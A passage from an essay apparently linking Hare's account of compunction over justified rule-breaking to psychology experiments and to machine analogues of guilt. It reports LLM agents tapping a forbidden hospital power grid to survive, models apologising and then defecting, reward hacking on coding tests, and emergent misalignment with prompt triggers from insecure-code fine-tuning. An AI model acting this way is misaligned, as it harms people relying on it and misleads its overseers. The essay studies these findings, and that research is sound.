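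After they switched, their answers on trials where honesty would have cost them money took 0.39 seconds on average, compared with 0.66 before. Reeck and Ariely infer that they had stopped deliberating. But pressing the same key every time is quicker whatever one feels, so the speed alone does not show that they had stopped feeling compunction. Still, somebody who no longer looks at the dots is probably not troubled by each false answer. On Hare's account, such a person has begun to lose the principle, because breaking it no longer troubles him. In a later experiment, people were less likely to reach this point if the researchers made their self-interested actions more noticeable to them.

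People may also move to serious wrongdoing more abruptly than the image of a slope suggests. In *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, Jacobs reports four experiments in which people tended to turn to corruption all at once rather than by small steps. If so, unease about minor breaches would give little protection against a major one, because many people would never commit the minor ones first.

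Something closer to caution than to compunction may also restrain people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, Welsh and his colleagues prevented cheating in one experiment by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand. A well-known 2008 finding that moral reminders also reduce cheating did not replicate. In the original experiment, participants who had just recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled books they read at school. But FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that across 19 replications with 4,674 people, those who had the moral reminder claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

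The failed replication is not evidence against Hare, who relied on upbringing rather than reminders. But it is a reason to be cautious about the other findings in this field, most of which come from samples of well under a hundred students and have not been tested in a study as large as the replication.

### Making amends for a thought

The father in Hare's example might make up for the lost picnic by taking his children on the river the next day. If people reliably made amends like this, compunction would have an effect even when it came too late to prevent the breach. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) predicted that people would want to reaffirm their values after merely thinking about violating them, and called this moral cleansing.

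In their first experiment, members of campus political groups judged whether people should be free to buy and sell such things as votes, human organs and the right to adopt orphans. The researchers call these taboo trade-offs because they set money against something that most people treat as beyond price. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to help a campaign against legalising the sale of adoption rights, half of them before considering the trade-offs and half afterwards. Liberals were more willing to help if they answered afterwards (5.68) than if they answered before (4.35), and so were conservatives (5.46 and 4.48). The order made no difference to libertarians, who saw little wrong with the sales, or to Marxists, who were keen to help either way.

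A second experiment came closer to a conflict of duties. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo trade-off, he could save Johnny, a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant, or spend the million dollars on other hospital needs. In what the researchers call a tragic trade-off, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another boy. Participants then said how willing they were to help a campaign for organ donation. Their average willingness was 4.88 after the taboo trade-off and 4.06 after the tragic one.

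These results are weaker evidence for Hare than they may seem. The participants only had to say they would help, and they had broken no principle themselves. Tetlock and colleagues allow that some of them may have learnt from the story that orphans or sick children needed help, which would give them a reason to volunteer without feeling tainted. The conflicts that interested Hare and Williams, where one duty defeats another, also resemble the tragic trade-off, after which people were less inclined to volunteer. Since every participant read about one kind of trade-off or the other, the experiment does not show whether reading about a tragic choice made anyone keener to help.

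The experiments do raise a difficulty for critical thinking. Hare wants people to be able to compare everything that matters on one scale, but Tetlock and colleagues found that many people are angry with anyone who compares certain things. If they have learnt their principles as firmly as Hare recommends, they may find critical thinking itself repugnant. That might protect them, since people who will not consider selling a child cannot talk themselves into it. But the protection may be weak, because Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic.

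### Do we think worse of people who choose easily?

Hare thought we should think worse of the commander in *The Cruel Sea* if he had felt no anguish, but he could only appeal to his readers to agree. The story about Robert tests this claim. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very difficult and made it only after long thought. The researchers combined ratings, such as how immoral and how disgusting the decision was, into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7.

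| Robert's choice | Easy and quick | Difficult and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |
| Johnny or money for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |

When Robert had to choose between two boys, people were less outraged if the choice had been hard for him, whichever boy he saved. This supports Hare's view of the commander, at least as a description of how people react. But when Robert had to choose between saving a boy, Johnny, and protecting the hospital's budget, people judged him more harshly if he thought for a long time, and most favorably if he chose Johnny at once. So people seem to want the difficulty of a choice to match what is at stake, and to think that a man should not struggle over whether a child is worth a million dollars.

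Two other studies fit this interpretation. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) found that people judge a bad act more harshly, and a good one more favourably, when the person decided quickly, because a quick decision suggests that he had no doubts. In a series of experiments, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) found that people trust someone who refuses to sacrifice one life to save several more than someone who approves of it, and are more willing to trust him with money. A reputation for caring about rules may therefore be worth having.

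None of this shows that people who mind breaking a rule are more trustworthy. To test Hare's claim, researchers would have to find out whether people who struggle over a justified breach are less likely to commit an unjustified one later, but these experiments measured only observers' opinions. The story about Robert also describes only how he decided. He might have thought for a long time because he wanted to choose correctly, and felt no compunction afterwards.

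### Two kinds of thinking, or one?

Hare offered his two levels as a philosophical distinction, not as a theory of the brain. But Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, has proposed a theory that looks much like Hare's. It covers cases such as a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a bystander on to the track. On Greene's theory, as *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) summarises it, the thought of pushing the bystander sets off an emotion like an alarm bell, which forbids the act, while slower, conscious reasoning counts the lives and recommends pushing. The case feels like a dilemma because the two processes give different answers.

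If Greene is right, compunction might outlast a decision because the alarm does not depend on the reasoning, and so need not stop when the reasoning goes against it. Fiery Cushman divides the mind differently. In his account, people learn to value some actions directly, from how they turned out in the past, and value others by working out what will happen this time. A girl whose parents have always scolded her for lying will come to dislike lying itself, so she will dislike telling even a lie that she knows will save someone. This account fits Hare even better than Greene's, because it explains the feeling by her upbringing and does not oppose emotion to reason. But it also suggests that her dislike could fade if she told many lies and nothing bad came of them.

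Both theories account for the feeling, but neither gives any reason to think that it keeps people from breaking rules without good cause, unless the alarm or the learnt dislike is strong enough to change what they do. A brain-imaging study by Speer and colleagues suggests that habits of honesty have some strength. According to the commentary *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, people who were usually honest had to exert control to cheat, and people who usually cheated had to exert it to be honest. This supports Hare's idea that a principle can become second nature, though the cheats show that what comes naturally to a person need not be a principle. The effort of going against a habit also need not be morally unpleasant. A right-handed person needs effort to write with her left hand and feels no guilt about it.

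Much of the evidence for two processes comes from stories like the trolley problem, and psychologists disagree about what these stories measure. A participant who says yes to sacrificing one person to save several may do so because she cares equally about everyone, or because the thought of killing bothers her less than it bothers other people, and her answer doesn't show which. The literature review in *Robots in the moral loop* adds that a yes-or-no format hides finer trade-offs, and warns against matching each philosophical theory with one mental process.

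Guzmán and colleagues therefore offered intermediate answers. Their 1,745 participants read about a war that country A was certain to win. It could fight on conventionally, which would kill millions of soldiers, or bomb the enemy's civilians, which would end the war sooner. Each participant faced 21 versions of the choice, with different numbers of lives at stake, and then all 21 again with one detail changed, such as whether the soldiers had volunteered. In every version, bombing the most civilians would leave the fewest dead. In at least one version, 71 per cent of the participants chose to sacrifice some civilians and save some soldiers. Greene and Cushman had suggested that the prohibition on killing is "non-negotiable", which implies that nobody would find such a middle course right.

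Their choices were also very consistent. Economists test consistency by checking that if a person's choices imply that she ranks one option above another, her later choices do not imply the reverse. Simulated participants who chose at random failed this test a median of 61 times, while most of the participants who had chosen compromises never failed it. They also responded to morally relevant details, giving civilians less weight if the civilians had supported the war. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have a single system that unconsciously weighs competing values and produces a verdict as an intuition. Greene replied that his theory does not rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that it still cannot explain compromises as consistent as these.

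This dispute matters for Hare because he thought that people could not settle most conflicts by asking which duty seemed weightier. The participants seem to have done so systematically. The result is closer to Ross's view that duties differ in strength than to two separate levels. Hare could reply that a consistent set of weights may still be the wrong one, and that most of the participants let more people die than they needed to. The researchers also asked them to say what they felt was right, even if they thought something else, so the experiment does not show that people lack a second way of thinking that might correct the first.

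In the model that Guzmán and colleagues propose, the mind builds a temporary ranking of the options and picks the best one, and then the ranking fades from memory. The civilians' lives count in that ranking, but nothing in the model explains why anybody should be troubled afterwards about the civilians who died. The alarm-like emotion in Greene's theory could explain it, but the theory has trouble accounting for the compromises. Guzmán and colleagues could have looked for a remainder by asking those who chose a compromise how they felt about it, and whether country A now owed anything to the families of the civilians it had killed.

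## How have machines been made to register a broken rule?

In Guzmán and colleagues' model, the ranking behind a choice fades from memory, so nothing about the losing duty lasts. Similarly, breaking a rule won't change how a machine acts later unless a programmer has it store something about the breach and use that in its decisions. Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, did this for armed robots in 2009.

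### A robot that loses its weapons

Arkin and Ulam's "ethical adaptor" is for attacks that do more damage than the robot predicted. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes it alongside an "ethical governor", which checks each attack before the robot fires. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it may attack. The governor blocks the attack because it treats the cemetery as a protected cultural site.

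The adaptor keeps a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they do not claim that the robot feels anything. After an attack, the robot estimates the damage from its sensors and soldiers' reports from the ground, and compares this with the estimate it made before firing. If the new estimate is worse by more than a set margin, the number goes up. Criticism from operators also raises it.

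To work out the increase, the robot adds up the damage, giving each kind a weight, and subtracts a threshold set for that robot. It then multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller for more important missions. In the worked example, a robot helicopter drops a guided bomb and expects no harm to civilians. Ground forces find two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. Each death has a weight of 1. Exceeding the permitted civilian casualties by one level has a weight of 50, and doing the same for damage to buildings has a weight of 25. The mission is of middling importance, so the factor is 0.75, and the threshold is in effect zero:

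0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The robot's guilt level has a maximum of 100. The designers group its weapons by destructive power and give the most destructive the lowest thresholds, so the robot loses its bombs before its gun. At 100 it loses every weapon, but it can still do reconnaissance. The level cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor, and an operator who lets the robot fire again must take explicit responsibility and accept an outside review. Arkin and colleagues say all the figures are arbitrary, and they tested the adaptor only in simulation.

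This record sensibly changes what the robot does later, since a robot that has just underestimated the damage may do so again. But the robot's guilt rises in response to harm it did not foresee, whereas Hare's compunction accompanies a breach that the person judges right. The commander in *The Cruel Sea* knows that his depth charges will kill the men in the water. A robot in his place would have predicted the deaths, so its guilt would not rise. Even if it counted two such deaths, they would be worth only 1.5 points out of 100 under the example's weights. The factor for importance also lowers guilt when more is at stake, although Hare thought that compunction grows with the seriousness of the occasion.

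The adaptor is closer to the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver, who is troubled by what he caused and not by a decision. But the driver may try to make amends to the child's family, whereas the adaptor does nothing for the victims. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to extend the work to compassion and remorse, particularly for robots that look after children or old people.

### Guilt that a partner can exploit

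The robot loses something through its guilt, but it has no competitors. Among agents that compete, those that feel guilt might lose to those that don't. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues study this with the prisoner's dilemma in *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The same two play for several rounds, and agents tend to copy strategies that earn more.

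Each agent has a guilt counter, which goes up by one when it does something it considers wrong, and a threshold. When the counter reaches the threshold, the agent can give up some of its payoff, which stands for an apology or self-punishment, to lower the counter by one. An agent with an infinite threshold never feels guilty, and one with a threshold of zero feels guilty as soon as it defects. The interesting strategy, which we can call the reformer's, is to defect in the first round, give up the payoff, and cooperate from then on.

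Pereira and colleagues compare a reformer that feels guilt after every defection with one that feels guilt after defecting only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt. The table gives average earnings per round over ten rounds, using one of their sets of payoffs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. The cost of guilt, chosen here for illustration, is 2.

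| Pair | Guilt after every defection | Guilt only with a partner who cooperates or shows guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Reformer and unrepentant defector | −1.1 and 1.8 | 0 and 0 |
| Two reformers | 0.7 each | 0.7 each |
| Two unrepentant defectors | 0 each | 0 each |

Under the unconditional rule, a reformer that meets an unrepentant defector loses 2 to guilt and then 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. The defector benefits greatly, and defectors always take over in the simulations. Under the conditional rule, the reformer stops cooperating with a partner that registers no guilt, so the defector gains nothing from it, and reformers still do well with one another.

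With these payoffs, reformers can dominate the defectors if the cost of guilt is between 1 and 9. If it is much higher, the reformers' payoffs fall too low to compete with agents who never incur it. If it is lower, they lose to a third kind of agent, which feels guilty and incurs the cost after each defection but keeps defecting. An agent can therefore register a breach, and incur a cost for it, without changing its behaviour.

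The conditional rule makes some moral sense. Someone who lies to a killer at the door has nothing to regret, because the killer had no claim to the truth, and an unrepentant defector may likewise have lost its claim to cooperation. But the agents check whether the partner shows guilt, not whether it has a claim. A father can mind breaking a promise to his children without knowing whether they would feel guilty in his place. The agents' guilt also follows defections made for gain, so it resembles remorse more than compunction. Once a reformer has taken its penalty, its counter returns to zero, and only the change of strategy lasts.

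### A guilt signal for language models

In the evolutionary models, the programmer decides in advance that guilt will turn a defector into a cooperator. A language model has no such rule, so researchers can give it a signal and see what it does. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of the same model in a simulated world where each needs power to survive for 13 turns. The copies can draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or tap a forbidden grid. Mohammadi and Yavari tell them that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that tapping it is "a major ethical violation".

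Some of the eleven models tapped the grid very often, even when they had enough power to survive without it. Mohammadi and Yavari chose two of the models that did this most, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, and gave them two signals. A variable called "Cortisol" rose after an agent tapped the grid, and one called "Endorphin" rose after it helped another agent or joined the others at the discussion table. When Cortisol was high, the agent's next description of its situation included the words "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake."

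When power was scarce, the rate of tapping, adjusted for how long the agents survived, fell from 69 to 15 per cent for Gemini and from 60 to 13 per cent for Qwen. The agents still sometimes tapped the grid, but afterwards some apologised, invited the others to talk, or gave them power. A combined score for cooperation and sociability rose from 0.2 to 10.94 for Gemini and from 3.4 to 16.21 for Qwen.

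Mohammadi and Yavari overstate their case when they say that the agents discovered these reparations without being told to make them, because a model told that it has an impulse to rectify its mistake has very nearly been given that instruction. The reparations also went to the wrong party. The agents gave power to one another, but the people who had lost it were in hospitals and homes, and none of the actions Mohammadi and Yavari describe returns power to the grid.

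They also compared the signals with a plain prompt containing the same moral and emotional directives, and with a version that stored a memory of each breach, including the turn, the rise in Cortisol and the guilt. The table shows the average number of times the four agents tapped the grid in a simulation.

| Power available | Model | Prompt only | Signals | Signals and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
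| Scarce | Gemini | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Scarce | Qwen | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Moderate | Gemini | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Moderate | Qwen | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Plentiful | Gemini | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Plentiful | Qwen | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Without memory, the signals did much better than the prompt only for Qwen when power was scarce, and they did worse than the prompt for both models when power was plentiful. Adding memory reduced the tapping in every case. So the lasting record seems to have caused much of the restraint, as one would expect if guilt restrains people partly by making them remember what they did.

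Agents with only the prompt sometimes planned to break the rule and compensate for it afterwards, which Mohammadi and Yavari call a "sin now, atone later" strategy. People do this too, and it is a danger for Hare's account, since someone who knows how much compunction a moral holiday will bring may decide to take one anyway. Mohammadi and Yavari think their signals prevented such planning because the signals arrived only after the act.

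The simulation does not test compunction about a justified breach, because no agent had a good reason to tap the grid. When power was scarce, all four agents could have survived by drawing 2.5 units each from the shared battery, and in the other conditions they did not need more power. The signal therefore always followed a wrong act.

### Apologies and what follows them

A language model can easily apologise, so it matters what it does next. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The researchers told both copies how the last round had gone, and each copy decided whether to apologise. Each then saw the other's decision and chose whether to cooperate or defect.

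In one experiment the payoffs were penalty points. A model that had defected against a cooperator had 0 points and its partner had 10. If the model apologised, it could take over some of its partner's points. Each model faced this situation 30 times. The last three columns cover only the trials in which the model took over at least one point.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Average points taken | Model then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
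|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved as one would hope of a repentant partner. Claude paid in fewer than half of its trials, and when it did pay, it usually defected afterwards. It did better when it apologised without paying, since 9 of those 16 trials ended in mutual cooperation. Mistral paid every time and often cooperated afterwards, but its partner took the points and defected in all but one trial. An agent like Mistral is in much the same position as the reformer that meets an unrepentant defector.

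Mistral also apologised when it had nothing to apologise for. When told that it had cooperated and its partner had defected, it apologised in all 30 trials, said it wanted to rebuild trust, offered no points, and then defected in all 30.

When apologies were free, Claude cooperated in about 73 per cent of the trials in which it apologised for its own defection, and in 41 per cent of those in which it did not. This difference doesn't establish that Claude's apologies meant something, because the models chose when to apologise, and the same features of a trial may have produced both the apology and the cooperation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, so they had too few trials without an apology to make the same comparison.

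Some of the failures may have come from confusion. Option A meant defecting, but in one trial Claude proposed that both players choose A so that both would do better, took over two points, and then defected, as it had proposed. It may have misread the payoffs rather than broken its word. The experiment also covers only one decision after each apology, and the models apologised for choices they had not made. Mistral could regret a defection that the researchers had assigned to it, but it had never set a duty aside in order to defect.

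In a condition that included a fictitious earlier round, Claude's apologies did depend on past ones. After its own defection, Claude apologised in about 70 per cent of trials if both players had apologised in the earlier round, and in 23 per cent if only Claude had. Gemini's apologies depended almost entirely on what had just happened.

### Agents that choose between duties

The language models received reports of breaches, but other researchers have built agents that face two duties and have to decide which to break. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, imagine a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If it moves on to a square where somebody is standing, it pushes the person into the water. Its two rules are to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning. The rules conflict when a person on the bridge blocks the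 way to someone who is drowning.

Baum and colleagues use John Horty's logic of default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. The robot first finds that both rules apply, and then that no next step would satisfy both. If it ranks rescuing above waiting, the rule about waiting is defeated, and a filter removes every action that does not lead to the rescue. If it has no ranking, it picks one of the two rules at random.

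The robot keeps the defeated rule and will wait at the bridge next time, much as Hare keeps the principle about promises on the afternoon he does not apply it. But breaking the rule leaves no trace in the robot, which changes only when a "moral judge", a person or another program, reports that it did wrong. If it waits while someone drowns, the judge tells it that it should have carried out the rescue, and it ranks the rescue rule higher from then on. If it rightly pushes someone aside to save a life, the judge reports nothing and the robot does not change.

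In that case the robot might still appear to make amends. The person it pushed is now in the water, so the rule about drowning would require the robot to pull her out. But it would do the same if she had slipped. Baum and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tests its agents on 1,000 simulated rescue missions. A user tells the agent to save one particular victim out of five before a deadline. The agent can carry two victims and may come close to others on the way. Entering a hazardous square breaks a rule. One version of the agent avoids hazards and picks up other victims whenever this improves the expected result. Another, called Dutiful, does so only if it can still reach its assigned victim in time.

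Entering a hazard also took extra time in one set of missions. In the missions without this delay, the version that was free to divert saved its assigned victim 51 per cent of the time, and Dutiful did so 81 per cent of the time. Dutiful also rescued more people on average, 1.54 against 1.36, and neither entered a hazard. This is a good result for keeping commitments, but Dutiful never abandons the person it was sent to save in order to save another, so it has no broken commitment to record.

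The other version does abandon people. If it turns aside and the assigned victim's deadline passes, the death lowers the score it uses to compare plans, but it keeps no record that it had undertaken to save this person in particular. The only relevant record in either version is Dutiful's note of a good deed, the one extra rescue it has already made, which stops it from making another.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, tried to model how people judge when a rule may be broken. They recruited 407 people to judge when it is acceptable to jump a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and kept the data of the 301 who passed attention checks. Someone who has dropped his spoon can probably fetch another without waiting, but someone who wants a soda cannot, even if serving him takes no longer. The participants also estimated the delay, the benefit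 to the person jumping the queue, and what would happen if everybody were free to do the same.

Awad and colleagues cite Hare for the idea that people break a rule when doing so brings about a better outcome. They add that people also break a rule when the person it protects would agree, as when someone takes coffee from a colleague who would gladly have offered it. These two reasons ought to leave different remainders. The colleague has no complaint, because he would have given up his claim. When someone pushes into a queue to buy water for an injured cyclist, though, the people waiting still have a right to their turn, and the person who pushes in would normally say sorry. But the model's output is a judgment about whether the act is acceptable, which can be the same in both cases.

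## Do AI systems need an analogue of compunction?

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes a robot that cares for a largely immobile patient at home. One of its rules is to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. The patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller, which the robot knows would do no harm. It tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor, but the connection is down. The robot can either break the rule or leave the patient in needless pain.

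Suppose that it ought to give the painkiller. The guilt systems that engineers have built so far would hardly respond, since most of them react to unforeseen harm or to wrong acts. An analogue of compunction would still have four things to do:

1. It would raise the bar for breaking the rule, so that the robot keeps trying to reach the supervisor and does not give out painkillers for a mild ache.
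2. It would make the robot tell the supervisor, once the connection is back, what it gave and why.
3. It would prompt repair. The supervisor no longer knows everything the patient has taken, so the robot should correct the record and watch the patient before anyone gives another dose.
4. It would keep the rule as strong as before, so that the robot asks first the next morning, when the connection works.

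Hare wanted compunction to make people reluctant to break a rule and to preserve the rule afterwards, whereas disclosure and repair are closer to what Williams and Sussman thought we owe the people we let down. In people, one feeling may produce all four. Engineers could build each into a robot separately, without the robot having to feel anything.

### Cogley's machine guilt

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley argues that robots working among people will need something like guilt. They cannot rely on fixed rules, because people are too unpredictable. People cope with new situations partly by learning from others' criticism, so a robot that copes equally well must also learn from criticism. Every robot will sometimes make mistakes, so it needs an internal state that leads it to revise its picture of the situation and avoid repeating them. Cogley calls this state "machine guilt".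 The robot must be able to represent that it acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was, and these representations must change how it rates the actions open to it.

This is a good argument for error correction, but a justified breach is not an error. If the care robot registers giving the painkiller as a wrong, it will rate giving painkillers lower, and may leave the patient in pain the next time the connection fails. If the supervisor praises it, it may come to give a higher rating to giving medicine without asking, and stop asking. Machine guilt works by changing how the robot rates what it did, whereas compunction, as Hare describes it, leaves a person sure that she was right to break the principle and as attached to it as before.

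Cogley borrows a test case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. In one of Cogley's versions, the aircraft does this deliberately because friendly forces had recently suffered serious losses after accepting a fake surrender. The aircraft wrongly lets one exceptional case override the rule against attacking soldiers who surrender. Machine guilt might correct this error, but only after the aircraft had killed the soldiers.

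### How one kind of breach can spread

Whether a system would generalise so badly depends on how it works. A program with a fixed list of rules can break one a thousand times without weakening it. A language model has no such list; developers shape its behaviour by training it on examples, and examples of one kind of breach can change its behaviour in many other ways.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced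 in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure answers, but to users who had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither control produced broad misalignment. They suggested that the legitimate request made the difference because it explains the insecure answer without supposing that the assistant is malicious.

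This seems to support the idea that a breach does less damage when there is a good reason for it, but the second control is not quite a justified breach. The rule against insecure code mainly protects the person who asks for the code, and a teacher who asks for vulnerable examples has waived that protection, much as a colleague might let someone take his coffee. The supervisor in Scheutz's example has not waived any protection.

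Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and found that it could also produce misaligned answers. They asked the models eight general questions and collected 100 answers to each. With the questions in their usual form, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero. It rose to 7.1 per cent when the questions included wording that resembled the training examples, saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and had a legitimate purpose. Asked about gender roles with this wording, one model answered that women belong in the kitchen. The rate for models trained on secure code stayed near zero. With GPT-4o, the control's rate was only 0.3 per cent.

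In ordinary conversation, then, the exception did not cancel the rule. But GPT-4.1 sometimes applied the exception more broadly than its reason justified, as if permission to write insecure code for a class were permission to say anything for a class.

Including good behaviour in the training data does not reliably prevent this. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish and contained poison and the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said he was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time when he said he was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who tested only the road-trip prompt would conclude that the model was safe.

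These models only loosely resemble a person who reasons that if a rule did not bind her last time, it does not bind her now. They learnt from hundreds or thousands of breaches, and in none of these had they weighed a reason against the rule. Dubiński and colleagues think that the models learn "conditional personas", different characters for different surroundings. On that view, they are more like a man who behaves well at home and badly abroad.

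Misaligned training examples can also arise without anyone planting them. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied emergent misalignment in the company's production training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that a model could remain misaligned in some contexts even after later training on human feedback. They also found that a technique called inoculation prompting substantially reduced the problem.

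### Asking for the breach

Inoculation prompting means asking, during training, for the behaviour one does not want. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by writing in the expected answer. If the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model cheated less on later prompts that did not ask for this. With two of the four training prompts they tried, it also solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example was a cheat.

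Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code. When tested without that sentence, the resulting models showed far less broad misalignment than models trained on the bare examples. Tan and colleagues think the sentence makes the bad answer less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. They think Betley's legitimate requests worked the same way.

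Inoculation and compunction both protect the rule by keeping the exceptional case separate from ordinary ones, but they use opposite methods. Compunction makes a person mind breaking the rule, whereas inoculation has someone ask for the breach, so the model learns less from it about how to behave when nobody asks.

However, inoculation may protect a model's general character without restoring its adherence to the rule it broke. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models went on writing insecure code even without the sentence about malice. They suggest this is because the sentence targeted the broad misalignment and not the narrow habit. Wichers and colleagues used prompts that asked for the narrow habit itself, and this reduced it. But the method is sensitive to wording. In their experiment on flattery, a prompt telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct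 became much less effective when they replaced "behave" with "respond".

The inoculating sentence can also become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated with the sentence about malice gave misaligned answers when told "You are a direct, honest assistant", although the same words had no such effect on models trained on secure code. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learnt to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. Restoring that prompt produced misaligned answers to other questions 21.6 per cent of the time when the training answers came from another model, and 11.6 per cent when they were GPT-4.1's own. When the answers were its own, prompts that only resembled the original had no effect. This is mildly encouraging, since a system that learns from its own exceptions would also learn from its own answers. *Consistency Training Along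 the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further remedy, which is to restore the trigger and train the model to answer as it would without it.

Tan and colleagues' findings are also a reason not to read too much moral psychology into these experiments. The researchers produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Liking such music breaks no moral rule, so emergent misalignment does not always begin with training a model to break one.

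### Would a good enough reasoner need it?

Hare's archangel would need no compunction, and if an AI system could reason as well as he does, a reluctance to break rules would only make it act worse. Whether present systems need an analogue of compunction therefore depends on how closely they resemble the archangel.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (*ContextAdapt*, 2026) tested 12 language models on professional rules and their recognised exceptions. A doctor, for instance, must normally be open with a patient but may withhold information that would itself cause the patient serious harm. Across 107 scenarios, the models' recommendations matched the professional codes 95.9 per cent of the time. The models rarely made mistakes about exceptions, and when they did, they more often followed the rule when an exception applied than claimed one that did not apply.

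That favours the archangel's side, but the models did less well when the researchers varied how much was at stake without crossing any threshold that would change the professional rule. Llama 3.1 70B met a doctor's duty of openness every time when the consequences of silence were serious, but only 8.8 per cent of the time when they looked minor. Confidentiality showed the reverse pattern. Ten of the 12 models were less likely to keep a medical confidence when more was at stake, and Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5 to 30 per cent. Three of the 12 models also scored all the answers, without being told which model had written them. They agreed with one another only modestly, but the overall effect of stakes appeared whichever model's scores the researchers used.

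Hare would probably see both as the failures of someone who has only a rule of thumb. Some of the models were fairly old and small, so the most capable systems may do better, though Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found no simple improvement with size or generation.

A rule may also lose force when a model considers it alongside others. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), researchers asked models to judge whether a piece of behaviour broke one of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The models saw either that rule alone or the whole set. When verdicts changed, they were almost always more lenient with the whole set. Many of the large changes concerned matters of style, such as being concise. But some concerned rules that the Model Spec places at its highest level, including one about acting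 within an agreed scope of autonomy and another about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm.

Those two rules would conflict for the care robot. Giving medicine without consulting anybody exceeds its agreed scope, and refusing leaves the patient in pain. Anthropic relies less on detailed rules. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe its approach as setting out high-level principles to guide a model, without trying to specify the right action for every situation. A model working from such principles has to do much of the judging itself, so it matters more that it judges well when it departs from one.

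Even a robot that reasoned as perfectly as Hare's archangel would have a reason to disclose the breach. Its supervisor cannot see inside it, so she cannot tell whether it reasons perfectly or only confidently. In either case she needs to know about the breach, because she is responsible for the patient and may have to correct the robot.

### Does it matter that nothing is felt?

Sparrow also objects in "Why Machines Cannot Be Moral" (2021) that machines cannot feel remorse. On this view, an analogue of compunction would imitate something that matters only when it is real.

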